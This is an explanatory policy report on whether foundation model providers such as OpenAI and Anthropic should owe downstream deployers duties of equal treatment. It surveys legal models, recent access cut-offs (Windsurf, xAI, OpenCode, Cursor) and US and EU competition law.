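# Nondiscrimination duties for foundation model providers toward downstream deployers

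## What would a duty of equal treatment require of a model provider?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these models and sell access to them. Deployers are companies that build their own products on a provider's model. Providers also sell their own applications, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, which often compete with deployers' products.

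A nondiscrimination duty would require a provider to treat similarly situated customers alike. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, proposes such a duty and compares it to net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not favour some internet traffic over the rest. "Nondiscrimination" in this debate refers to the treatment of business customers, so the duty would not address a model that gives worse answers about one ethnic group than about another.

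### The supply chain

Suppose a small company sells a coding tool, and a programmer who pays for it asks it to fix a bug. The tool selects the relevant files, adds the company's own instructions and sends everything to a model provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets a deployer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The provider runs the model, returns the corrected code and charges the company for the amount of text sent and returned. The provider also offers the programmer its own coding tool, which runs on the same model.

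In March 2026, Cursor had more than a million daily users. It offered them OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while competing with both companies' coding tools, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*.

The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" differently, to mean a professional user of a finished system, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool. EU law often calls the company that builds the product a "downstream provider", and Teichmann (2026) calls it an "integrator" in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*.

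The coding company buys several things, and the provider can vary each separately. Price and speed are the easiest to see. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text, often a short word each) at standard speed, $5 for slower processing and $20 for faster. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the usual speed on one model, and lists guarantees of uptime and response time separately.

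Usage limits are also part of what a customer buys. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on the Start tier can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests a minute and spend up to $500 a month, while a customer on the Scale tier can send up to 13,000 requests a minute and spend up to $200,000 a month. Anthropic describes all its limits as maximums and does not guarantee that customers can reach them. Speed, error rate, uptime and usage limits together make up quality of service, which is distinct from the quality of the model's answers.

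Providers can also offer different customers different model versions. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to keep supplying its existing models for another eleven weeks but withheld future ones. Safeguards, which are any measures that make harmful use or output less likely, can differ by customer as well. OpenAI says in the same notice that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners, partly to ensure safety at scale. Support varies too. Anthropic's largest customers arrange their limits with an account team, while new customers fill in a request form.

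A provider could hold back a rival without cutting off its access, by giving it new versions a month late or by not raising its usage limits as its customer base grew. A duty that covered only price would not prevent either tactic.

### Four obligations

People who argue about access to models often treat four different obligations as one.

A duty to deal obliges a supplier to serve a customer but need not settle the terms. The D.C. Circuit (2012), a US federal appeals court, upheld a rule of roughly this kind for mobile networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, had ordered carriers to offer each other data roaming on "commercially reasonable" terms, and Verizon sued. The court found that the rule left "substantial room for individualized bargaining and discrimination in terms". Verizon had to make an offer, but it could strike a different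 bargain with each carrier. Without the requirement of commercial reasonableness, a supplier could comply by naming a price that nobody would pay. European cloud-switching rules contain no equivalent duty to deal. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, they protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not customers whom the provider drops.

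A nondiscrimination duty would require a provider to treat similar deployers alike. Ramzanali and Rajan would apply it to access, latency (the delay before an answer), cost and quality of service, so a provider that cut off the coding company while still serving similar companies would breach it. But the duty would not set a minimum standard for those terms, so a provider that charged every deployer the same ruinous price would comply.

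FRAND stands for "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", a phrase best known from patent licensing. A company whose patent is essential to a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones, commonly promises to license it to everyone on FRAND terms. These terms limit how much the company can charge, as well as how differently it can treat customers. FRAND governs only the terms, so the obligation to supply has to come from a promise or a statute. Congress used nearly the same words in 1996 for interconnection, the linking of rival telephone networks so that their customers can call each other. Under the U.S. Code's *Interconnection* (2011) section, an established local telephone company must connect its rivals on "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" terms, and both sides must negotiate in good faith.

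Common carriage is the oldest and broadest of the four. English courts imposed it on innkeepers and ferrymen, and American law extended it to railways, telegraphs and telephones. Under the U.S. Code (2011), a common carrier must provide service on reasonable request, charge just and reasonable rates, avoid unjust discrimination and publish a schedule of its charges. Traditionally, the carrier may not charge anyone more or less than the schedule, which rules out the private bargains that FRAND licensing allows. The FCC has since dropped the schedule requirement for some services. The D.C. Circuit concluded that common carriage "is not all or nothing", and a legislature could likewise impose only some parts of it on model providers.

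The table applies the four obligations to the coding company, assuming the provider has no accepted reason, such as fraud by the customer, for its conduct.

| What the provider does | Duty to deal | Nondiscrimination duty | FRAND terms | Common carriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes its API to all outside companies | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the law compares outsiders with the provider's own products | Forbidden if the provider has promised access | Forbidden |
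| Cuts off the coding company alone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the provider has promised access | Forbidden |
| Charges the coding company twice what a similar customer pays | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Charges every deployer the same excessive price | Allowed, until the price amounts to a refusal | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Negotiates a private contract with each deployer | Allowed | Allowed if similar customers get similar terms | Allowed if similar customers get similar terms | Forbidden in the traditional form |

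### Equal to whom?

A rule of equal treatment must also specify whose treatment sets the standard. The interconnection statute requires a telephone company to give a rival a connection at least equal in quality to what it provides "to itself or to any subsidiary, affiliate, or any other party".

The mildest version of the duty compares unrelated deployers with each other. If the coding company and the maker of another independent coding tool buy similar volumes, they should get similar prices, limits and model versions. An investigator could check much of this from contracts and invoices.

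A stricter version compares deployers that have a tie to the provider with those that don't. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers and uses OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that OpenAI therefore has an incentive to favour Harvey over other legal startups, though they do not report that it has done so. An investigator can use contracts and invoices here too, but also needs to know who owns what, and ownership changes. OpenAI's fund led an early investment round in Cursor's maker in 2023, less than three years before OpenAI gave notice to Cursor.

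The strictest version of the duty would require a provider to serve deployers no worse than it serves its own products, a standard lawyers call parity. Without parity, a provider could meet the duty by treating all outside deployers equally badly. For example, it could give every independent coding tool low usage limits and late access to new releases while keeping the best service for its own tool.

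Parity is hard to apply because a provider does not sell to its own coding tool, so there is no internal price to compare with what the coding company pays. The retail price is a poor substitute. LLMBase's *Cursor 3 launches agent first coding interface*, which draws on reporting by Wired, describes $200 monthly subscriptions to the providers' coding tools that include over $1,000 worth of usage. If that figure reflects API prices, a deployer would pay more than five times as much as a subscriber for the same usage. The gap may be discriminatory, but many subscribers probably use far less than the maximum, and the API price includes a profit margin that the provider has no need to charge itself. A regulator would have to construct an internal price before it could judge whether the gap was unfair.

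Parity also applies to engineering. The FCC (2006) interconnection rules required telephone companies to design connections for rivals to the same technical criteria and service standards they used inside their own networks, even if callers noticed no difference. An equivalent rule for model providers could cover matters outside the API contract. For example, the team that builds the provider's own coding tool may try a new model months before release, or ask the researchers to train the model on the tool's commands. Some of this is an ordinary benefit of making both products in one company, and a strict parity rule would require the provider to share that benefit or give it up. But the provider's motive to discriminate is also most direct here, because every programmer who leaves the rival tool may become the provider's own customer.

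### Who is similarly situated?

No serious proposal requires identical terms for everyone. Customers are similarly situated if they are alike in the respects that may lawfully affect terms, such as volume, cost to serve and risk. A company that sends a billion requests a month may get a discount that isn't available to one that sends a thousand.

Telephone law has a procedure for such disputes. According to the Benton Institute's *The paid prioritization ban in historical context*, the complaining customer must show that it received a service "like" the one another customer received, and that the carrier treated the two customers differently. The carrier must then justify the difference. Ramzanali and Rajan write "similarly situated customers" where the telephone statute has "like communication service", which could shift some of the burden of proof to the customer. Under the telephone test,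 the carrier has to raise and defend any relevant difference between the customers. If the complaint itself must show that the customers are alike, the coding company may have to prove this at the outset, without seeing anyone else's contract.

Published price tiers are consistent with equal treatment. Congress allowed telephone and telegraph companies to charge different rates for day and night messages, and for press and commercial ones. OpenAI's fast mode resembles the day rate because any customer can choose to pay double for faster service. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, a short companion to Ramzanali and Rajan's paper, would allow different levels of service but forbid discrimination among customers who buy the same level.

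Tiers that a customer cannot buy are harder to judge. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and may start new organisations below its standard limits, which it describes as a precaution against fraud and abuse. A coding company founded last month would then have less capacity than an established competitor with the same number of users. The reason is plausible, and the limits rise automatically as the newcomer builds a record, so this difference would probably survive a challenge. Anthropic's *Service tiers* also describes a Priority Tier, now a legacy product, that is open only to organisations with an existing capacity commitment, so no newcomer can qualify, however good its record. Above the Scale tier, Anthropic negotiates limits case by case, so an outsider cannot tell from the published page whether two large customers got the same deal.

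The definition also has to settle whether competing with the provider counts as a relevant difference. If it does, the duty requires very little, because the coding company is never similarly situated to a customer that does not compete. Otherwise, providers will give other reasons for treating customers differently, some of them good. OpenAI, for example, did not cite competition when it stopped supplying Cursor. It said it could not be confident that the new owner, SpaceX, would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's other companies had broken them. Someone applying a nondiscrimination duty would have to decide whether a sister company's past breaches make a customer riskier or just make the provider less willing to serve it.

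### Model quality, safeguards and monitoring

Ramzanali and Rajan wrote their rule for commercial terms, and it addresses safety mainly through exceptions for fraud, security risks and other misuse. A duty that also covered safeguards and monitoring would face difficulties that hardly arise with model quality.

Equal model quality is the easiest requirement to defend. Once a provider has trained a model, it can serve the same version to two similar deployers at about the same cost. A provider that gave the coding company a weaker version would struggle to find a reason other than rivalry or a shortage of computing capacity. Models with dangerous uses are an exception. OpenAI, for instance, sells one life-sciences model only for approved internal research, through a vetting programme.

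Giving every deployer identical safeguards may be the wrong aim. A company that tests its clients' software for security holes needs a model that will discuss attacks in detail, and a homework app for children needs much stricter filters than a coding tool does. Equal treatment could mean that every deployer may choose from the same set of safeguards. It could also mean that every finished product is equally safe. This is a stricter requirement, because a provider can build age checks and warnings into its own application, while a deployer that buys only the model has to build them itself.

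Monitoring is the provider's review of usage to detect misuse, in single requests or across whole accounts. A deployer may well want less of it, since the company that reviews its coding tool's traffic also sells a competing tool. Ramzanali and Rajan would bar providers from using a deployer's nonpublic business information to compete with it. In its own tool, the provider can usually tell which account holder sent a request, but through the API it may see only the coding company's account, even though thousands of programmers use that company's tool. To identify a misuser there as reliably as in its own tool, the provider would need the coding company to share information about its customers.

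## How have model providers treated deployers unequally so far?

In five cases between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI openly restricted access to their models or announced that they would. In four of them, the affected company belonged to a rival model developer or was reportedly about to. The fifth concerned independent coding tools that ran on Anthropic's consumer subscriptions.

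### Windsurf

Windsurf made a coding tool that competed with Claude Code and ran by default on a Claude model. In early June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "thinking" version of 3.7. Windsurf wrote at the time that it had less than a week's notice, in an announcement that now appears as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) because Cognition later bought the company. *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025) reports that Windsurf's chief executive said the notice was less than five days.

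A month earlier, the press had reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing resources, though The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) treats the OpenAI reports as the main reason. The two reasons are compatible, because a provider short of capacity has to choose whom to serve, and Anthropic did not want to choose a future part of OpenAI. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay.

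Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough at first. It removed the three models for free and trial users and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a 25% discount. Customers could also "bring their own key", which means opening an Anthropic account and entering the account's access code in Windsurf. Anthropic then bills the customer directly. Customers can still use the model this way, but the deployer can no longer include it in the price of its own product. Ramzanali and Rajan cite media reports that some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors.

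OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. In July, Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that brought it Windsurf's chief executive and other leading staff. Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company, and news of that purchase came on 14 July. Two days later, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model they could previously use only with their own API keys.

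Ramzanali and Rajan use Windsurf as the central example in their argument for a neutrality rule. Their account agrees with Windsurf's on the main events, but their claim that Anthropic "cut off Windsurf's access" is too broad, because some capacity remained through other hosts and customers' own keys. They also omit how soon Anthropic restored direct access after Windsurf's sale to Cognition, which bears on Anthropic's motive. They suggest that Anthropic had a further incentive to hold Windsurf back because it was selling Claude Code to the same programmers. But Anthropic restored direct access even though Windsurf still competed with Claude Code under Cognition. This fits the OpenAI explanation better, although Anthropic was also adding capacity at the time.

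### OpenAI and xAI as customers

On 1 August 2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Two accounts of the dispute, *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, don't mention a notice period. OpenAI's staff had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with their own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic called this a breach of its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, train competing models or reverse-engineer the service.

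OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry, and noted that it had not restricted Anthropic's access to the OpenAI API. OpenAI was not a deployer in the usual sense, since it was using Claude for comparison and not in a product. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse took this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would qualify.

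In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. In a memo quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, an xAI co-founder wrote that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". He wrote the memo after the block had begun, so the staff probably had no warning. VentureBeat's unnamed sources said Anthropic was enforcing its commercial terms.

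Accounts differ on what xAI had been doing. The journalist who broke the story reported that xAI staff used Claude to speed up their development work, which could include ordinary programming. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), xAI was using Cursor to help train and test its model, which would be a much clearer breach. Either way, xAI could use its own Grok models instead. Cursor kept its own access to Claude but could no longer offer it to xAI, one of its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper. A duty that covered only the deployer's own terms might not cover a restriction on the deployer's customers.

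Brookings warns that Anthropic could apply the same clause to deployers. A ban on building "a competing product or service" could cover any coding, legal or financial tool that overlaps with one of Anthropic's. Brookings also writes that every major provider has a policy that lets it disconnect competing applications. However, the Google and OpenAI clauses it quotes forbid only developing competing models. Anthropic does not seem to have applied its clause as broadly as it could. Cursor, one of Claude Code's main competitors, was still offering its users Anthropic's models in March 2026.

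### Outside tools on Claude subscriptions

Anthropic sells Claude subscriptions, which include Claude Code, at flat monthly prices of up to $200. OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, let subscribers use the same allowance outside Claude Code by sending Anthropic's servers the identifying information that Claude Code would send. Anthropic blocked this method on 9 January 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the same day that subscribers' usual tools had suddenly stopped working. Kilo, which makes another coding tool, complained in *The Subsidy Was Never About You* (2026) that the block came without announcement or warning. Anthropic's filters also banned some users' accounts by mistake, and the company reversed those bans.

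These tools could still use Claude through the API at API prices, so Anthropic denied them only the subscription price. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that outside tools produced bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic could not diagnose. VentureBeat adds that users often blamed the model when something went wrong. Many developers suspected that the real reason was cost, since heavy users could get far more out of a subscription than they paid for it.

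OpenCode's users could switch to Claude Code, pay for the API, or buy OpenCode's new $200 plan, which reportedly used a business connection to Claude. OpenAI also worked with OpenCode to let ChatGPT subscribers use their plans in it, and gained some of Anthropic's unhappy customers as a result.

Anthropic then changed its policy several times. According to Kilo, it wrote the ban into its terms of service on 19 February. Late on a Friday in early April, it announced that from the next day subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents. According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), subscribers could still use Claude in such tools if they paid through the API or a new pay-as-you-go option. The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher than before.

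The head of Claude Code blamed "unsustainable demand". VentureBeat later described a technical side to the problem. A coding tool repeatedly sends the model much of the same text, and the provider saves money if it can reuse its earlier processing of that text. Anthropic designs its own tools to maximize this reuse. If outside tools do it less well, they cost more to serve, and a nondiscrimination duty would normally allow a surcharge, but only in line with the extra cost. Anthropic has not published figures that would show whether the jump from subscription to API prices matched that cost.

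In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside tools again, but with a separate allowance. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that from 15 June they would get a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on their plan, and pay API rates after that. A subscriber on the top plan would have had $200 of usage in outside tools, compared with perhaps $1,000 or more in Claude Code. The proposed change was unpopular, and OpenAI responded by courting Anthropic's heaviest users, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

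Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) tells subscribers that use through third-party apps still counts against their ordinary limits. The notice does not name OpenClaw, so it is unclear whether the April exclusion still applies to it.

### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told Cursor it intended to end their contract and proposed 12 November as the last day. Cursor would keep the existing models until then but would not get Astra (OpenAI's next model) or any later model. OpenAI said the eleven weeks' notice was the longest the contract provided for, and it was far longer than the notice Windsurf received.

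OpenAI gave distrust of SpaceX as its reason and cited two examples. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI. Musk also admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that it needed to be sure how customers used Astra, because more capable models brought it "a new level of accountability".

The timing followed from a change-of-control clause, which lets one party leave a contract when the other gets a new owner. OpenAI could use the clause only for a limited period after the purchase, and would have lost the right to leave under it by waiting to see how SpaceX behaved. Such clauses are common in business contracts. A nondiscrimination duty would have to specify whether a provider may use one whenever a customer's owner changes, or only when the new owner makes the customer riskier.

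The market research firm IDC (2026) saw a commercial benefit for OpenAI as well, because its coding tool, Codex, would no longer compete with a leading alternative that ran on the same models. That does not show that OpenAI's stated reason was false. Musk had sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, and lost in May, so the company had reasons for distrust that had little to do with coding tools. But the public record does not show how much each motive mattered.

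Cursor was better placed than Windsurf had been. Its users could have kept using OpenAI's models with their own API keys, at standard prices. Since July, Cursor had also offered Grok 4.5, which it released jointly with SpaceX's AI division, on every plan. In March, a Brookings article had described Cursor as built largely on Anthropic's models, which did not depend on OpenAI. The article argued that a refusal to supply can destroy a rival only if the rival has no other supplier, and that the leading coding models had become about equally good. Cursor's position supports that argument better than Windsurf's does, because some Windsurf users left even though it offered them a discounted Gemini model.

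*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for ending supply to Cursor when the date arrived, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams but did not say what it was.

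Neither OpenAI's August notice nor its December announcement suggests that a regulator was involved, and Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) presents the reversal as an agreement between the two companies. If the new protections address OpenAI's original worry, a contract achieved the purpose of the cut-off with less harm to Cursor's users. It probably helped that the customer belonged to one of the world's largest companies, since a startup would have had less to bargain with.

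### Refusal, delay, price and degraded service

The table sorts the cases by what the provider did. Some appear twice.

| Type of treatment | Documented cases | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Windsurf (most direct capacity); OpenAI; xAI's staff; Cursor (announced, then reversed) | Good: public statements by the companies, except for xAI, where it rests on a leaked memo and unnamed sources |
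| Delayed versions | Windsurf and Claude Sonnet 4; Cursor and Astra | Good, but both delays were part of a wider dispute over supply |
| Price | Outside tools on Claude subscriptions | Good: Anthropic announced the terms |
| Degraded service | None by a model provider; one by a cloud company | A regulator's finding about chips |

All the refusals involved a rival model developer. None of these cases shows a provider cutting off an independent deployer simply because its application was too successful, although Windsurf's treatment made startups fear this. Independent competitors were most clearly disadvantaged on price, because programmers paid more to use Claude in an outside tool than in Claude Code.

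The best evidence of degraded service comes from cloud companies, one step further up the supply chain. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, published a report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to Ramzanali and Rajan's summary, the FTC found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve its partner, a big model developer. They do not name the companies. The FTC had ordered companies to hand over internal information, which a startup cannot do, so a startup could mistake the same treatment for an ordinary shortage.

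The finding shows that a supplier has favoured a partner in this way, but not that model providers do the same to deployers. Ramzanali and Rajan warn that a provider could throttle a competitor's service in ways harder to detect than cutting it off. They present this as something "one could imagine" and give no example of a model provider doing it.

The lack of documented cases of hidden degradation is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A cut-off is easy to notice because requests fail, customers complain and reporters ask the provider why. A deployer whose answers arrive half a second later, or whose requests fail slightly more often, can't easily tell whether it is being treated differently. Demand changes through the day, a model's answers vary from one request to the next, and a provider that is short of capacity may slow down everyone. To recognise discrimination, the deployer would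 need to know how similar customers fared at the same moment, but it sees only its own traffic. The public record would therefore contain several cut-offs and almost no hidden degradation whether or not providers were degrading anyone's service.

The number of open refusals doesn't indicate how many hidden ones there are. Kaplan explained Anthropic's decision about Windsurf on a conference stage, and a company that can refuse a customer so openly has little need to do it in secret. If a law banned refusals, a provider that still wanted to hold back a rival would have to find a less visible method. But degrading a deployer's service would damage the provider's reputation as well as the rival's if users blamed the model when an outside tool worked badly, as they did with Claude.

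## Does existing competition law already forbid it?

Competition law in the United States and the European Union can force a company to supply a rival, but only if the company has great market power. Several model providers compete closely, so a deployer that sued one of them today would probably fail to meet that first requirement. If one provider became dominant, a US court would start from the provider's freedom to choose its customers, while an EU court would give weight to the provider's decision to open its API to outsiders.

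### The American freedom to refuse

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals. Courts usually look for a market share of about two-thirds or more before calling a company a monopolist. Having a monopoly is legal in itself, and even a monopolist may generally choose its customers. Three Supreme Court cases show how narrow the exceptions are.

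In Otter Tail (1973), an electricity company held franchises to supply towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some franchises expired, towns tried to set up their own distribution systems. They needed power from outside, and the company owned the transmission lines. It refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they bought elsewhere, although it carried power for other customers. The Supreme Court held that the company had illegally used its lines to protect its retail business.

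Aspen Skiing (1985) concerned a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. For years it sold a joint pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth, but then it withdrew. Highlands tried to rebuild the pass by buying the larger company's lift tickets and bundling them with its own. The larger company refused to sell them and also turned away vouchers it could have redeemed for full cash value. The jury could infer that the company had given up immediate profit to weaken a smaller rival, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* calls this the foundational refusal case.

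Trinko (2004) is the case closest to a complaint about worse service. Verizon had a statutory obligation to share its local telephone network with rivals. A New York law firm that bought its service from one of those rivals complained that Verizon filled rivals' orders late, after its own, or not at all. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. Verizon had never chosen to sell these services to rivals, so its reluctance did not suggest that it was sacrificing profit. Regulators were also already supervising Verizon. The Court described Aspen Skiing as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

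A model provider is in a weaker position than Verizon on one point, because it sells API access voluntarily. But lower courts have since made the exception narrower still. In FTC v. Facebook (2021), the FTC challenged Facebook's policy of keeping competing apps off its platform. As Slawson explains, the trial court set three requirements for such a claim:

1. The monopolist previously dealt with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit.
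2. It still sells the same product to other similarly situated customers.
3. Its refusal suggests that it gave up short-term profit to harm competition, and had no valid business purpose.

The second requirement resembles a nondiscrimination duty, but unequal treatment is not enough unless the other two requirements are also met. For the third, the court required that harming competition be the "only conceivable rationale" for the sacrifice. It found Facebook's policy plainly lawful as applied to rivals Facebook had never dealt with. The FTC's other examples were too old to support an injunction.

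Slawson applies the test to cloud companies that sell computing power to AI developers. If a dominant cloud company had spare capacity and dropped every AI customer except a favoured partner, a plaintiff would easily win. If the company moved the capacity to its own models and they improved substantially, the plaintiff would lose. If the models improved only slightly, Slawson expects even that to be a sufficient excuse. The same reasoning would help a model provider that was short of chips.

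The first requirement also makes it safer for a provider to withhold a new model from the start than to sell it and stop later. A deployer that received each release a month late would struggle to show that the provider had ended an earlier arrangement.

Complaints about price face another obstacle. In linkLine (2009), internet companies said that AT&T charged them so much for wholesale lines, and its own retail customers so little, that they could not compete. The Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to sell at wholesale does not break the law by squeezing rivals this way unless its retail price is predatory. An independent coding tool that pays API prices while competing with a provider's cheap subscription would therefore have to show, among other things, that the subscription sells below cost.

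### Price discrimination and the FTC

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 forbids a seller, even one without a monopoly, to charge competing buyers different prices for "commodities of like grade and quality" if the difference may harm competition. Congress passed it to protect small shops from the discounts that chain stores obtained.

Courts have read "commodities" to mean goods and have refused to apply the Act to services such as mobile telephony. API providers run the model on their own computers, so a court would probably treat API access as a service. A deployer could argue that providers meter and sell tokens by the unit, like electricity, which some courts have accepted as a commodity. Even if that argument succeeded, the Act only covers differences between sales, so it would not apply to a refusal to sell or a provider's supply to its own coding tool.

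Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids "unfair methods of competition", including some that the Sherman Act does not cover. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC said it could act against coercive or exploitative conduct that tends to harm competition, without always having to define a market or prove market power. On that view, it could challenge an abrupt cut-off by a provider that was not a monopolist. But a deployer cannot sue under Section 5, and the usual outcome is an order to stop the conduct, without damages.

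Courts have also resisted ambitious uses of the power. In the 1970s, the dominant publisher of US airline timetables gave small commuter airlines worse listings than it gave large carriers, and the FTC ordered it to stop discriminating. A federal appeals court set the order aside in Official Airline Guides (1980). The publisher did not compete with the airlines and had no monopoly to gain in their market, and the judges did not want the FTC to replace a company's business judgment with its own. A deployer could distinguish the case if the provider sells a competing product, but not if its only objection is that another independent company got better terms.

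### Dominance and indispensability in the EU

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. A company is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers, and the EU's Court of Justice normally presumes this at a market share of 50%. Zapata Sevilla adds in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* that control of data and the ability to lower quality also matter in digital markets. In 2024, he thought it was too early to say which model providers were dominant, so he assumed dominance to examine the rest of the law.

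For refusals to supply, the traditional test comes from Bronner (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper and wanted to use the country's only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers, which belonged to a much larger publisher, Mediaprint. According to Noerr's *Easier access to (non-)essential digital platforms and other facilities* (2025), a company in this position must show that:

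- the owner of the facility is dominant;
- the facility is indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute;
- the refusal is likely to eliminate all its competition in the downstream market;
- the owner has no objective justification.

Bronner could not meet this standard. It could sell papers by post and through shops, and a large enough publisher could have built a second delivery service. Bronner also complained of discrimination because Mediaprint delivered another outside newspaper. Mediaprint answered that the other newspaper had bought a package that also included printing, and the complaint did not change the outcome.

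A deployer would rarely pass this test while several providers sell comparable models. A coding tool that loses access to Claude can send its requests to GPT-6 or Gemini, even if its users preferred Claude.

### Platforms opened to outside companies

In February 2025, the Court of Justice relaxed the rule for platforms that their owners had built for others to use. The case concerned Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Enel, an Italian energy group, asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations. Google had templates only for media and messaging apps. It refused, citing security and the resources a new template would need, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million.

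Castillo de la Torre (2025), in *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, notes that the Italian authority had tried to satisfy the Bronner test by arguing that drivers had no convenient and safe alternative while driving. The Court made that argument unnecessary by holding that refusing access to a platform like Android Auto can be abusive even if the platform only makes the outside app more attractive (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23*, 2025). The refusal could have hindered competition even if Enel and its competitors had kept growing without Android Auto.

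The owner may refuse access that would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or that is technically impossible. Otherwise the owner must build what the outsider needs within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate price.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has applied this reasoning to AI companies that want to use WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta banned general-purpose AI assistants from the programming interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving only its own Meta AI. It readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) found that the fee had much the same effect as the ban. The Commission's preliminary view was that Meta had abused a dominant position by closing infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

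On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta objected that large companies such as OpenAI would get free use of a product that other businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Slaughter and May, which represents Meta, says the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August.

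The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The main investigation continues, and the order may be overturned in the appeal. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* notes that the General Court suspended a similar order in 2001, in a case about pharmaceutical sales data.

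Lawyers disagree about what the Commission must prove. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* says the final decision will depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* treats the ban as a refusal under Android Auto, which would not require proof of indispensability. The Commission's wording fits the Android Auto reading better, and Steptoe accepts that withdrawing access is easier to challenge than refusing it for the first time.

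### Does a model API resemble Android Auto?

A public model API fits the judgment well in several respects. The provider publishes instructions and prices, invites outside companies to build on the model, and already serves many of them. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) explains that, in the Court's view, a company that has admitted some outsiders does not fundamentally change its economic model by admitting others. A deployer could also show fairly easily that a leading model makes its product more attractive, since some users left Windsurf when it lost most of its Claude capacity.

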